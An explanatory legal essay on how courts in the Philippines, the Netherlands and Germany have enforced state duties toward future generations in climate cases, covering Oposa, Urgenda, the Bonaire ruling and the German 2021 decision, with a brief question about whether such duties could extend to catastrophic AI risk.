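# Court enforcement of state duties to future generations: the climate rulings and catastrophic AI risk

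## What it means for a court to enforce a duty to people not yet born

Since 2015, judges in several countries have held that their governments owe legally enforceable duties to limit climate change, and some judges relied partly on the interests of people too young to vote or not yet born. These cases are part of what is usually called future generations litigation, in which someone alive today asks a court to make the state take account of people who will live later. The underlying idea has a longer history in philosophy, and Bertram (2023), in *For You Will (Still) Be Here Tomorrow*, credits one of its most influential versions to John Rawls, who argued that principles of justice may not treat generations differently merely because one comes earlier or later.

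The lawsuits respond to a gap in ordinary politics. Governments answer to present voters, but some of the harm they cause or allow falls on people who have no vote. *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance* (Pedersen and Sulyok, 2024) describes short-termism as an ingrained feature of democratic decision-making, and *Litigating for the Future* (Koistinen, 2025) observes that future generations have almost no economic or political power in the present. *The Legitimacy of Judicial Climate Engagement* (Kuh, 2020) argues that courts should therefore intervene. It treats non-voting minors and future generations as a disenfranchised group, holds that protecting such groups is part of a court's constitutional job, and concludes that judges who turned climate cases away out of respect for elected bodies abdicated that job. Those judges had reason to hesitate,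 though, since nobody elected them to represent the unborn either, and the unborn have given them no instructions.

Most recent case law concerns climate change, but Pedersen and Sulyok worked from the hypothesis that the main legal difficulties in these suits are not specific to it. If that is right, the reasoning might also apply to other dangers, including catastrophic AI risk, which is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control through misuse, accident or the system's own conduct. No known ruling requires a state to guard against that risk. Whether a court could impose such a duty, and whether it would still bind the state after a change of government, depends on legal concepts that climate and environmental cases have already strained.

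"Future generations" here means people not yet born. Children alive today are a separate group because they can sue in their own names, usually through a parent or guardian. Courts often treat the two groups as one, and Pedersen and Sulyok call a clear distinction "sorely lacking" in judicial practice. Legal systems also differ in how far ahead they look. Official guidance in Wales asks public bodies to think at least ten years ahead and ideally twenty-five, a span in which most of the people affected are already alive. The Iroquois principle of the seventh generation extends much further, to people whom nobody now living will meet.

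### The legal vocabulary

Suppose a ministry licenses a private company to run a chemical dump. The lining will last about eighty years, and then the dump will leak into a town's drinking water.

A **duty to protect** is a state's legal obligation to act against a danger to people's rights, whoever causes the danger, so the ministry cannot answer a complaint by blaming the company. European human rights lawyers call it a positive obligation. Such a duty normally corresponds to a right that some person holds, but most of the people who will drink the polluted water do not exist yet. An **objective duty** avoids this problem because it binds the state even though no particular person holds a matching right. It is then unclear who has **standing**, the legal entitlement to bring a claim before a court, when the state does nothing. A five-year-old in the town may live long enough to drink the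 water and has at least an argument for standing, but the child's future grandchildren have nobody to bring a claim for them.

Even with a proper claimant, the judge may decline to decide the case. A matter is **justiciable** if a court can decide it by legal standards rather than leaving it to politics. A court can plainly decide whether the ministry broke its own rule on the thickness of linings. How much the present town should pay for cleaner water in eighty years looks more like a question for a budget debate. Much of the argument in the climate cases is about which kind of question the judges face. If the court finds a breach, it chooses a **remedy**, such as a bare declaration that the licence was unlawful, a deadline for a new lining, or a numerical limit on leakage.

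Finally, the **legal anchor** is the source of the duty, which may be an ordinary statute, a constitution or a treaty. It determines how easily a later government can remove the duty. If the dump violated only an ordinary statute, the next parliament can keep the dump by amending that statute.

### Three routes to a duty

Claimants have used three legal routes to seek protection for future generations. The most direct extends living people's rights forward in time. In *Urgenda*, for instance, the Dutch Supreme Court based an order to cut emissions on the rights to life and to private and family life. This route makes standing easier to establish because the claimants already exist, but it protects the unborn only to the extent that their interests coincide with those of someone alive. Pedersen and Sulyok point out that scientists now project drastic climate effects within fifteen to twenty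 years, where they once placed them in a distant future, and suggest that this gives the claims considerably more weight with judges. Some of the success of "future generations" arguments may therefore come from the harm being expected sooner.

Courts can also rely on constitutional clauses that mention future generations. A growing number of national constitutions contain such clauses, most often about the environment, public finances or political rights. Article 20a of the German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life out of responsibility towards future generations, and the German Constitutional Court drew on it in 2021 when it held that present law may not use up future freedom. An explicit clause gives judges a textual basis for considering future generations, but it does not specify how many generations count or how much the living must give up.

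The remaining route is through treaties and customary international law, which binds states because they consistently follow its rules as a matter of legal obligation. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that Australia had failed to take adequate measures to adapt to climate change. This failure deprived the claimants of the ability to pass their culture on to their children and to future generations, and so breached a treaty right to culture. The claimants were alive, so the decision partly stretched existing rights again, this time under a treaty. The International Court of Justice has since used stronger language. It recognised fairness between generations as a "manifestation of equity in the general sense", according to *The climate opinion that validates us*, a column in the Philippine newspaper Daily Guardian. The columnist sees a similarity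 to a Philippine judgment from some three decades earlier.

### *Oposa v. Factoran*

That judgment is the usual starting point for the claim that living people may sue on behalf of the unborn. Children from all over the Philippines sued Fulgencio Factoran, the secretary of the Department of Environment and Natural Resources. They wanted a court to make him cancel all existing timber licence agreements, the government permits that let companies log the country's forests, and stop the department from renewing licences or issuing new ones. The children said they represented their own generation and "generations yet unborn".

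They based their suit on Section 16 of Article II of the 1987 constitution, which requires the state to protect the people's right to "a balanced and healthful ecology". The case was hard because this clause is in a declaration of principles and state policies, outside the Bill of Rights, and lawyers had understood it as a statement of policy on which nobody could sue. The clause also refers only to "the people" and does not mention future generations. The trial judge dismissed the suit.

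In *Oposa v. Factoran* (July 1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines reversed that dismissal and held that the right was enforceable despite its position in the text. The judges reasoned that the right concerned self-preservation, and that rights so basic need not even be written in a constitution, since people may assume they have existed as long as humankind has. The court said the framers had written this one down because they feared that later generations would otherwise "inherit nothing but parched earth incapable of sustaining life". It accepted that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and, based on what it called intergenerational responsibility, for the generations after them. It sent the case back to the trial court without cancelling any licences.

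Foreign scholars celebrated the standing ruling, while Antonio Oposa, the lawyer who brought the case, admitted that Philippine lawyers hardly knew of it. The dispute since then has been over how much of the ruling is binding. In systems that follow precedent, later courts must follow the reasoning a decision needed to reach its result, while its other remarks, known as *obiter dicta*, may persuade but do not bind. The law professor Dante Gatmaytan, the case's most persistent critic, considers the passage on the unborn *obiter dicta*. Gatmaytan (2015) argues in *The end of cute* that the children had their own right to a healthy ecology, so the court would have decided everything the same way had they never mentioned anyone else. In Gatmaytan's view, the ruling on standing was "never doctrinal", and litigators have not used it because they have not needed to.

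Whatever the status of the 1993 passage, the Supreme Court issued special rules of procedure for environmental cases in 2010 that let any Filipino citizen sue on behalf of others, "including minors or generations yet unborn". Gatmaytan still objects that the unborn cannot file anything themselves, and that a present-day citizen gains nothing by filing for them. A 2015 case brought in the name of whales and dolphins seemed to support this view. The court saw no need to decide whether the animals had standing, because the rules already allowed the humans beside them to sue.

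Gatmaytan's argument about the result of *Oposa* is persuasive, but Gatmaytan concedes that invoking future generations would make a difference if their rights were tied to the relief sought, so that a court had to order more protection because the damage lasts longer. Nobody asked for that in *Oposa*, but the climate claimants asked for something close to it, since their cases depend on how much states must do now and how much they may postpone.

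Justice Marvic Leonen raised another objection in a separate opinion in the whales and dolphins case, *Resident Marine Mammals of the Protected Seascape Tañon Strait v. Angelo Reyes* (Leonen, 2015). Leonen agreed with the result but worried that a judgment won in the name of the unborn may bind them, though they will live in other circumstances and may want other things. Leonen would allow such suits only if there is a clear legal basis for representing others, the concern rests on an existing legal right, the people represented, including those still to be born, cannot have conflicting interests, and the threatened catastrophe is so imminent that protection cannot wait. Leonen would prefer that the court abandon the precedent altogether. Read literally, the condition about conflicting interests is close to impossible to meet, since some future Filipinos might well prefer the schools that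 logging revenue could have paid for. But the worry about binding future people has much less force where the danger is extinction or a permanent loss of control, because the harm itself would take the choice away from them.

The firmer legacy of the case, though it drew less attention abroad, is that a citizen can sue on the constitutional right to ecology without waiting for a statute. Butac, Estrada and colleagues write in the *Philippine Law Journal* that the right now counts as "actionable and self-executory".

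The country went on losing forest after the judgment, La Viña (2008) said in a lecture fifteen years later, *The Future of Environmental Law and Governance*. Only a few timber licences remained by then, and the last were due to expire by 2009, so the children had nearly got what they asked for, though not necessarily because of the case. But loggers were still at work in the Sierra Madre mountains, most of them now illegally. Factoran (1994), the defendant, agreed with La Viña that courts are poorly equipped to settle environmental conflicts. Courts can also stop a ministry from protecting a forest. Factoran recalled a trial judge who issued a fresh restraining order as soon as an earlier one lapsed, which gave an illegal logger time to move the rest of the timber out.

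### From promise to court order

*Oposa* established a right that no ordinary majority could repeal, but its practical results disappointed nearly everyone. It helps to compare the later rulings by who has the power to undo each commitment.

| Form of commitment | Example | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Political promise | The Declaration on Future Generations, adopted at a United Nations summit in 2024 | The government that made it or any successor, by changing its mind or doing nothing |
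| Statute | The Philippine pollution control decree of 1976, which the Clean Water Act of 2004 repealed | An ordinary majority in the legislature |
| Constitutional duty | The Philippine right to a balanced and healthful ecology | Whoever can amend the constitution, usually by a larger majority, a referendum or both |
| Court order | The order to clean up Manila Bay | The court that issued it, or a higher one; sometimes the legislature, by changing the law on which the order rests |

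Treaties are hard to place in this order. A government can usually leave one by giving notice, which may be easier than amending a constitution, but leaving strains diplomatic relations in a way that repealing a statute does not. Customary international law has no exit procedure, but often no court has the power to enforce it.

A duty is much stronger in a constitution than in a statute. *Artificial Judicial Environmental Activism* (Gatmaytan-Magno, 2007), an earlier article by the same critic of *Oposa*, describes the Philippine hierarchy of laws, with the constitution at the top, followed by statutes, and then agency regulations and local ordinances. Each layer must conform to those above it, and judges strike down a statute that conflicts with the constitution. A new majority can therefore repeal its predecessor's environmental statutes but remains bound by the constitutional duty.

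How much of an obstacle Section 16 is depends on the judges. Gatmaytan-Magno reviewed the Supreme Court's main environmental decisions after the 1987 constitution and found *Oposa* to be an aberration. In a 2002 case about a sports complex in Davao City, for example, the court ruled that the environment department had to exempt the project from environmental impact review because it did not resemble anything on a 1981 list of sensitive projects and areas. Section 16 had not changed, but it had very little effect in cases where builders and power companies wanted something.

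A court order is a strong commitment because officials who disobey it risk punishment for contempt, but its strength depends on the law it enforces. If the order enforces a statute, the legislature can often undo it by changing the statute. If it enforces a constitution, a hostile government has fewer options: it can amend the text, persuade the judges to change their minds, or delay compliance. Judges may also tire of supervising compliance. In November 2020 the Philippine Supreme Court was still supervising the clean-up of Manila Bay when a political party asked to join the case and to have the environment department held in contempt. Leonen (2020), in *Metropolitan Manila Development Authority v. Concerned Residents of Manila Bay*, voted against both requests and urged the court to close the case and hand supervision of the clean-up to the executive.

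## Urgenda: the Netherlands is ordered to cut emissions by 25 per cent

In November 2012, Urgenda, a Dutch foundation that campaigns for a faster transition to a sustainable society, asked Prime Minister Mark Rutte to cut national greenhouse gas emissions by 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. The government refused and Urgenda sued. Three courts in turn ordered the state to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent by the end of 2020. The Philippine judges in *Oposa*, by contrast, had recognised a right but sent the case back to a trial court to work out what the government had to do about it.

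The state accepted that climate change was a dangerous threat and that emissions had to fall by 80 to 95 per cent by 2050. For 2020, however, it wanted to do only its share of a 20 per cent cut across the European Union, and to speed up afterwards. The lawsuit was therefore about how quickly the state had to cut emissions and whether a court had the authority to decide that.

### From negligence to human rights

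The order stayed the same through all three judgments, but its legal basis changed. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019), the Hague District Court found in June 2015 that Urgenda could not enforce any duty under the environmental clause of the Dutch constitution, the UN climate convention or European Union law. It also held that Urgenda could not rely directly on the European Convention on Human Rights because, as a foundation, it was not itself a victim of any breach.

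So the District Court turned to negligence, the part of private law that makes people liable for harm they cause through carelessness. It drew on the criteria of *Kelderluik* ("cellar hatch"), a 1965 decision about a café customer who fell through a hatch that a deliveryman had left open. A judge applying them considers how likely an accident is, how bad it would be and how hard it would be to prevent. The District Court found that climate change would probably do grave harm unless states acted, and noted that the state had not argued that a cut of 25 to 40 per cent would be an undue burden. It chose the bottom of that range because it thought a higher figure would intrude on the government's discretion.

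In October 2018 the Hague Court of Appeal upheld the order, but based it instead on Articles 2 (the right to life) and 8 (the right to respect for private and family life) of the Convention. Individuals can invoke both articles in Dutch courts, and Article 3:305a of the Dutch civil code lets an interest group sue on behalf of people whose interests are similar enough to pool. Urgenda could therefore invoke the residents' rights for them, even though it had no such rights of its own. The Supreme Court agreed in December 2019.

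This change made the duty much harder for a later parliament to remove. The duty of care is part of the civil code, an ordinary statute. The Convention is a treaty, and Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution require judges to apply its binding provisions and set aside any statute that conflicts with them. To remove the duty, the Netherlands would have to leave the Convention, change its constitution or persuade the judges to read the two articles differently.

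### How the Supreme Court reached 25 per cent

Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a state must act when it knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people's lives or welfare. The Dutch state argued that climate change was too general a danger to meet this test. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands replied that a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if it will take several decades to materialise. The victims don't have to be identified in advance, since the two articles can protect the population of a whole region. The harm doesn't have to be certain either, as long as it is a sufficiently genuine possibility. The state must respond to such a risk, but it can choose how.

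The court also limited this duty. The duty may not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden, and a state that takes reasonable and suitable measures has not broken the Convention just because the disaster still happens. The Dutch state made little use of these limits. It cited the short time left before the end of 2020 and the competitive position of Dutch companies. The judges answered that the order had been in force since 2015 and that other EU countries had much stricter climate policies.

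The state had a better argument, which was that Dutch emissions are a small part of the world's, so a slightly larger Dutch cut in 2020 would have no measurable effect on global temperature. The court answered that each state is responsible for its own share. It relied partly on the general law of state responsibility, where the UN's International Law Commission gives the example of several countries polluting the same river and each answering for its own conduct. The court reasoned that if a small share were a defence, almost every country could use it and nobody could hold any of them to account. The Court of Appeal had added that Urgenda could hardly summon all the other states before a Dutch judge.

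Warming rises roughly in line with total emissions, so the world has a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide it can still emit while keeping warming below a given temperature with a given probability. Every tonne that the Netherlands avoids leaves more of that budget, so the court concluded that "no reduction is negligible". This argument suits a danger that builds up with each tonne emitted, but it would need reworking for a danger that one careless actor could cause whatever everyone else did.

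The court still had to turn "its own share" into a number. It accepted that dividing the work among countries is in principle a political matter, and said that judges may set a minimum only in clear-cut cases, but it considered this case clear-cut. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published a scenario with a reasonable chance of keeping warming to two degrees, in which developed countries cut their emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020. Governments referred to this range at successive climate conferences from Bali in 2007 to Paris in 2015, but never made it binding.

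The judges used the "common ground" method to turn a non-binding range into a legal minimum. Under this method, the European Court of Human Rights interprets the Convention in light of standards that states widely share, including standards that the state being sued never formally accepted. The Supreme Court treated the repeated endorsement of 25 to 40 per cent as common ground, and took 25 per cent as the least the Convention required.

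The state objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group. The court replied that the state had given no reason why the Netherlands, which is rich and has very high emissions per person, should do less than the group. The state also argued that the IPCC's next report, published in 2013 and 2014, had made the range out of date. But that report gave no targets for 2020, and 87 per cent of its scenarios for staying below two degrees relied on later removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere with technology that did not exist on the necessary scale.

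The state's own record hurt its case at least as much. Until 2011 the Dutch target for 2020 had been 30 per cent. In October 2009 the environment minister had written to parliament that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent to stay on a credible path to two degrees. The government later lowered its target and never explained the change in terms of climate science. When the Court of Appeal asked what the state's targets for 2030 and 2050 would imply for 2020 if the line were extended backwards, the state answered 28 per cent. The judges would have had less to work with if the ministry had never written down what it thought necessary, which gives future ministries an incentive not to record such assessments.

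Finally, the state argued that a court may not order parliament to legislate, and that many of the available measures would require legislation. Under Dutch law, a judge can generally order anyone with a legal duty, including the government, to perform it. Earlier case law had made an exception for orders to pass laws, because whether a law is desirable is a political choice, and because a judgment binds only the parties to a case while a statute binds everyone. The Supreme Court held that these reasons apply only when a judge dictates what the law must contain. A judge may declare that the lack of a law is illegal, and may order the state to reach a goal, provided that ministers and parliament choose the means.

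On this view, the 25 per cent was a goal, and the state could choose how to meet it, for example by closing coal plants or raising taxes. By the time of the final judgment, though, the state had fewer options, because it had only one year left and few measures work that fast. The answer to the wider complaint, that unelected judges should stay out of climate policy altogether, was that the constitution requires Dutch judges to apply the Convention, even against the government.

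### Present residents and future generations

The final judgment in *Urgenda* was based on the rights of people already alive, although the case is known as a victory for future generations. The District Court had allowed the foundation to sue on behalf of later generations too, but in the Supreme Court its claim concerned only current residents of the Netherlands. The Court of Appeal had found it entirely plausible that people already alive, especially the young, would suffer the effects of climate change in their lifetimes, and the state did not dispute that Urgenda could sue for them. Neither the Court of Appeal nor the Supreme Court therefore had to decide whether people who do not yet exist have rights under the Convention.

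In its judgment, the Supreme Court quoted a clause from the UN climate convention about protecting the climate for "present and future generations". The court used the clause to show that every country has to do its part, not to identify who held the rights.

People born later still benefit from the order, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for hundreds of years. But if climate scientists had expected the serious harm to begin in 2150, the court's reasoning would not have applied, however terrible the harm, because no one alive today would have faced it. The court read "immediate" broadly enough for the duty to cover several decades, but only until roughly the end of the lives of today's children.

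### How the Netherlands reached the target

The District Court's order took effect at once, despite the appeals. The government promised to start carrying it out but took no measures to do so until 2019, according to *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change* (Mayer, 2023). Benoit Mayer, a law professor and critic of the ruling, has made the most detailed estimate of what it achieved.

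In 2015 the state expected to cut emissions by only 17 per cent by 2020. By the time of the appeal judgment in 2018, the forecast had risen to 23 per cent, with a range of 19 to 27. The government still projected 23 per cent in a report to the UN dated 20 December 2019, the day of the Supreme Court's judgment. Much of the rise from 17 to 23 per cent came from new assumptions about fuel and carbon prices and from new accounting methods. For example, statisticians had raised their estimate of 1990 emissions, which made the same emissions in 2020 count as a larger percentage cut. The Supreme Court remarked that the country was getting closer to its target on paper, although the real situation was more serious.

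Statistics Netherlands first estimated that emissions had fallen by 24.5 per cent by 2020, just short of the 25 per cent ordered. The official inventory of April 2022, which used better data, put the cut at 25.5 per cent, from 220.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 1990 to 164.3 million in 2020. Using the inventory's margin of error, Mayer calculates a 69 per cent probability that the true cut was at least 25 per cent.

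Dutch emissions fell by about 9 per cent between 2019 and 2020, and much of that fall was due to luck. Pandemic restrictions reduced travel, and emissions from transport fell by 15 per cent. Natural gas was also unusually cheap, so power companies burned gas instead of coal, and emissions from the energy industries fell by 16 per cent. In 2021 gas prices rose, the economy recovered and the winter was cold. Emissions rose again to an estimated 167.8 million tonnes, only 23.9 per cent below the 1990 level.

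Ministers took measures that they explicitly tied to the ruling. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands*, a compliance record by an intergovernmental organisation that works on democracy, lists the early closure of the Hemweg coal plant, a cap on output from the remaining coal plants, a tax on imported waste and a doubling of the year's renewable energy subsidy budget to €4 billion. Several came too late to affect emissions in 2020, including the coal cap, which applied only from 2022. The government also lowered the daytime motorway speed limit, but because of a separate court decision on nitrogen pollution.

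Mayer compared what happened with a hypothetical Netherlands in which Urgenda had never won. For example, Mayer estimates that the coal unit at the Hemweg plant emitted 2.4 million tonnes in 2019. Without the ruling, it would have stayed open until the end of 2024, but it would have run much less in 2020 because gas was so cheap. Emissions from Amercentrale, a coal plant of similar age and efficiency that stayed open, fell by 49 per cent that year. If Hemweg's had fallen by the same proportion, it would have emitted about 1.2 million tonnes in 2020, so Mayer credits the closure with avoiding that amount.

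To estimate the effect on global emissions, Mayer deducts the emissions that moved elsewhere. Dutch consumers replaced Hemweg's electricity with imports, which Mayer assumes cancelled 70 per cent of the saving in 2020. The closure also freed permits under the EU's emissions trading scheme for other companies to use, which Mayer assumes cancelled a third of what was left. On these assumptions, the 1.2 million tonnes saved in the Netherlands reduced global emissions by only about a quarter of a million tonnes.

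The same exercise for each of the main measures gives these estimates, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

| Measure | Start | Dutch emissions in 2020 | World emissions, 2020 to 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early closure of the Hemweg coal plant | End of 2019 | −1.23 | −0.76 |
| Extra subsidies for renewable energy | First projects approved in September 2020 | −0.01 | −1.20 |
| Tax on imported waste | 2020 | −0.03 | +2.72 |
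| Biofuel in the fuel for inland shipping | 2023 | None | −0.46 |
| Total (with rounding) | | −1.27 | +0.31 |

The measures therefore cut Dutch emissions in 2020 by about 1.3 million tonnes, or 0.6 per cent of the 1990 level, and slightly raised global emissions over the decade. Mayer concludes that the Netherlands met the target mostly for reasons unrelated to the case, and that the case did not help the climate overall.

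The first conclusion is right that the contribution was small, but the country met the target so narrowly that even a small contribution mattered. A cut of exactly 25 per cent would have meant emissions of 165.4 million tonnes. Actual emissions were 164.3 million, and adding back the 1.3 million that Mayer attributes to the measures gives 165.6 million, a cut of 24.9 per cent. On Mayer's central estimates, the country would have just missed the target without the measures, although the uncertainty in the inventory is much larger than this difference. Closing Hemweg would also have saved more in a year with normal gas prices than in the pandemic year, because the plant would have burned more coal.

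The claim that global emissions rose depends on including the waste tax. The other three measures together reduce global emissions by about 2.4 million tonnes. The tax raised emissions because British waste that Dutch plants used to burn for energy went to landfill instead, where it gives off methane. No court required the tax, but Mayer reasonably argues that a short deadline and a purely national target encourage ministers to shift emissions abroad.

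Mayer's figures also cover only measures that the government adopted to carry out the ruling. In 2019 the Netherlands passed a Climate Act with a target of cutting emissions by 49 per cent by 2030 and concluded a national climate agreement with detailed plans for each sector. International IDEA notes that both were already under way, but says the case added pressure to speed them up. Nobody has measured that pressure, and Mayer is sceptical of it. The share of Dutch people who called climate change a very serious problem rose by 19 percentage points, faster than in the EU as a whole, but in Mayer's view hurried and ineffective measures may also have reduced support for climate policy.

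### An order with an end date

The order covered emissions only up to the end of 2020. The government assumed that it also had to keep emissions at or below the ordered level in later years, but Mayer finds the legal basis for this unclear. Emissions rose above that level in 2021, but no new judgment followed. International IDEA lists the case as implemented and says that the country no longer met the 25 per cent target in "subsequent years". However, it relies on Mayer's article, whose figures end with 2021. Emissions fell below the ordered level again in 2022, when gas was extremely expensive.

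The order against the previous government also bound the coalition that took office in 2017, though this was a mild change of government, since Rutte remained prime minister. The new coalition appealed to the Supreme Court and lost. A coalition that took office after 2020, when the order no longer applied, inherited a weaker constraint, a precedent that the Convention obliges the state to do its part. For a court to set a new figure, somebody had to sue again and show what the minimum share was by then.

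The short deadline still had advantages, because anyone could check the result against a single number and ministers could not meet it with a promise about 2050. But it favoured measures that cut emissions quickly. The extra renewable subsidies barely lowered emissions in 2020 and lowered them far more in later years, when the order no longer applied.

### Bonaire: an order to put targets into law

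Greenpeace Netherlands brought the next major case, on behalf of the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands. Eight residents sued alongside it. In September 2024, the Hague District Court admitted Greenpeace's claim but not the residents' claims, according to the litigation database Climate Case Chart's entry *Greenpeace Netherlands and 8 citizens of Bonaire v the Netherlands*. The court held that Greenpeace already represented the residents' interests and that they had not shown a personal and direct effect that would justify separate claims.

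On 28 January 2026 the court ruled that the state had breached Article 8 of the Convention and Article 14, which forbids discrimination. Rechtspraak's *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*, the judiciary's summary, says the state had treated the islanders differently from people in the European Netherlands without good reason. Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026), a legal commentary, calls the discrimination finding unique.

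The remedy looks like the reverse of the one in *Urgenda*. In 2026 the judges required legislation but let the state choose the percentage, whereas in 2015 they had set the percentage and let the state decide whether to legislate. According to *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, the state must write absolute emission targets for the whole economy into national law, with interim targets up to 2050, and must draw up and carry out an adaptation plan that covers Bonaire by 2030. The state has eighteen months to set the targets and must also show how much the Netherlands can still emit, through a carbon budget or in some other way.

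An order to set targets in law should last longer than an order to meet a single percentage in a single year, because the targets will remain in the statute book until parliament changes them. It also comes closer to what the Supreme Court ruled out in 2019, an order to pass legislation with a particular content. The District Court required a law and specified what kind of targets it must contain, though it did not choose the numbers. A higher court could see that as setting a goal, which is allowed, or as dictating the content of legislation.

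The ruling came during a change of government. In a letter of 2 February, the outgoing Dutch government told parliament that more had to happen and that the next cabinet would have to decide what. The new cabinet announced an appeal on 10 April, in a letter published under the heading *Kabinetsaanpak Klimaatbeleid* (2026). It had doubts about the legal framework and about the obligations that the court had derived from decisions at UN climate conferences. It also objected that the court had included international aviation and shipping, which specialised UN bodies regulate. The cabinet acknowledged that the order applied in the meantime, so it asked the appeal court to suspend the part about emission targets.

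Quell (2026) reported in *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling* that a July investigation by the public broadcaster NOS found the government was not taking measures to meet its obligations. A member of parliament then asked the climate minister whether everyone in the Netherlands, including the state, must obey court orders. The minister acknowledged that they must, answering only "Ja" ("Yes") in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Teunissen* (Van Veldhoven-van der Meer, 2026).

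On 24 November 2026 the Hague Court of Appeal refused most of the state's request to suspend the order. The state may leave international aviation and shipping out of the targets for now, because Greenpeace had never asked for them and the District Court should not have included them (Dagblad010, *Hof*, 2026). The rest of the order stands while the appeal continues, and the targets must be in law by 28 July 2027 (Gore-Langton, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*, 2026). The current cabinet took office after the District Court ruled and thinks the ruling is wrong, but it must prepare the legislation even though it may win the appeal.

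A government that dislikes such orders could also try to limit who can ask for them. Both Urgenda and Greenpeace sued under Article 3:305a, which, unlike the Convention, is ordinary legislation. In 2023 the lower house of parliament asked the government in a motion to consider stricter requirements for interest groups with idealistic aims, especially on how representative they are. A strict enough rule could prevent a foundation like Urgenda from suing without changing the state's duty to protect.

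If parliament stopped groups from bringing these claims, the claims might still reach the courts. The District Court turned the eight Bonaire residents away partly because Greenpeace was already representing them, and that reason would no longer apply if Greenpeace could not sue. Article 13 of the Convention also requires an effective remedy in national courts for anyone with an arguable complaint that the state has violated their rights. Dutch judges would therefore come under pressure to hear more claims from individuals.

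## The German ruling of 2021: present law may not use up future freedom

On 24 March 2021, Germany's constitutional court decided four climate complaints together. It heard 45 individuals, including ten German minors and fifteen people living in Bangladesh and Nepal, but declared the claims of two environmental associations inadmissible. Dutch judges did the opposite in the Bonaire case a few years later, hearing a campaign group and turning away the individual residents.

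They challenged the Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019. The Act required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, and set yearly ceilings until then for energy, industry, transport, buildings, agriculture and waste. Its long-term aim was greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050, when the country would emit no more than forests, soils and other sinks absorb. It contained very little for the twenty years in between, requiring the government to set further ceilings only once, in 2025, by ordinance, a form of law that ministers make themselves. The ordinance needed parliament's consent, but parliament was taken to have consented if it had not considered the ordinance within six sitting weeks.

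The complainants argued that the ceilings up to 2030 were far too generous and that Germany would later need an "emergency stop". The Act expressly ruled out lawsuits based on it, so they relied on the Basic Law, the German constitution. In the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), all eight judges agreed that part of the Act was unconstitutional, but they rejected most of the complainants' claims, including the kind of argument that had won in the Netherlands.

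### What the complainants lost

The complainants mainly argued that the state had failed in its duty to protect life and health under Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, and property under Article 14(1). The judges confirmed that this duty covers climate change, even though Germany cannot stop climate change alone, but they found that the state had not breached it.

This follows from how German courts review different kinds of complaint. If the state restricts someone's freedom, judges can work out fairly precisely what it would have to stop doing, and they examine its reasons closely. If the state is accused of doing too little, it could usually do more in many different ways, and parliament is entitled to choose among them. The court therefore finds a breach of a duty to protect only if the state has taken no precautions, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate for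 the goal, or if they fall well short of it.

The judges gave two examples of policies that would fail, and the Act adopted neither. Cutting emissions without ever aiming at neutrality would be manifestly unsuitable, because the planet keeps warming as long as carbon dioxide accumulates. Letting the climate change and relying only on adaptation, such as higher dykes, would be completely inadequate.

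The complainants replied that even the Act's stated goal was too weak. The Act adopted the limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which states aim to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C, but the complainants thought only 1.5°C would protect them. The court answered that scientists can compare the damage at different temperatures, but their findings do not determine how much warming to accept. It said parliament could reasonably assume that flood protection and cooler, greener cities would deal with the remaining danger to health in Germany. Two studies predicted that existing measures would cut emissions by only 51 or 52.2 per cent by 2030, but the court thought there was still time to make up the difference.

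Fifteen months earlier, the Dutch Supreme Court had used the right to life to set a minimum percentage cut in emissions, but the German judges derived no such figure from the right to life in their own constitution. A parliament that sets a respectable goal and starts moving towards it will almost always satisfy the German test, even if it moves too slowly.

The court also rejected the claims of the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal. It thought Germany might owe people abroad a duty to limit its emissions, but left the question open because it found no breach either way. It reasoned that within Germany the state can combine emission cuts with adaptation, and judges must consider both when deciding whether protection falls well short. Germany cannot build dykes in Bangladesh, so judges cannot make that assessment for people there. Minnerop (2021), in *The ‘Advance Interference-Like Effect’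 of Climate Targets*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that if cutting emissions is the only protection Germany can give these people, it should have to cut more. That seems the better inference if Germany owes them a duty at all.

The two associations lost because German law does not let anyone bring a constitutional complaint as an "advocate of nature". Article 20a of the Basic Law, the clause on future generations, gives individuals no rights. When parliament added the article in 1994, it decided against a personal right to environmental protection and placed the article outside the constitution's list of fundamental rights. The judges acknowledged that Article 20a would have more effect if associations could sue on it, but left that change to those who can amend the constitution.

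Unborn people have no fundamental rights now, whether as individuals or as whole generations. The state still has an objective duty to protect their life and health, which the court considered especially important where harm is irreversible. Nobody can file a complaint based on that duty alone, but it can affect the outcome of a case that a living person brings, which is roughly what happened in this case.

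### How emissions allowed today restrict freedom later

The winning argument was based on Article 2(1) of the Basic Law, which protects a general freedom to do almost anything within the limits of the law. Almost all of these activities currently cause some carbon dioxide emissions, including heating a flat, driving to work, and making cement or clothes.

The state will have to restrict these activities, because Article 20a also covers the climate. Warming stops only when net emissions stop, so the German Federal Constitutional Court read the article as requiring climate neutrality eventually. The article sets no temperature limit, so the judges took one from the Act, whose opening section names the Paris limits as its basis. In their view, parliament had used that section to specify what the constitution requires, so the limit it chose became the constitutional standard.

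A temperature limit implies a carbon budget, so each tonne of emissions that the law permits before 2030 leaves less for later. As the budget shrinks, the constitutional duty to protect the climate carries more weight against other interests, though it never takes absolute priority. Once the budget is gone, the state can allow further emissions only where another constitutional interest, such as a fundamental right, outweighs that duty.

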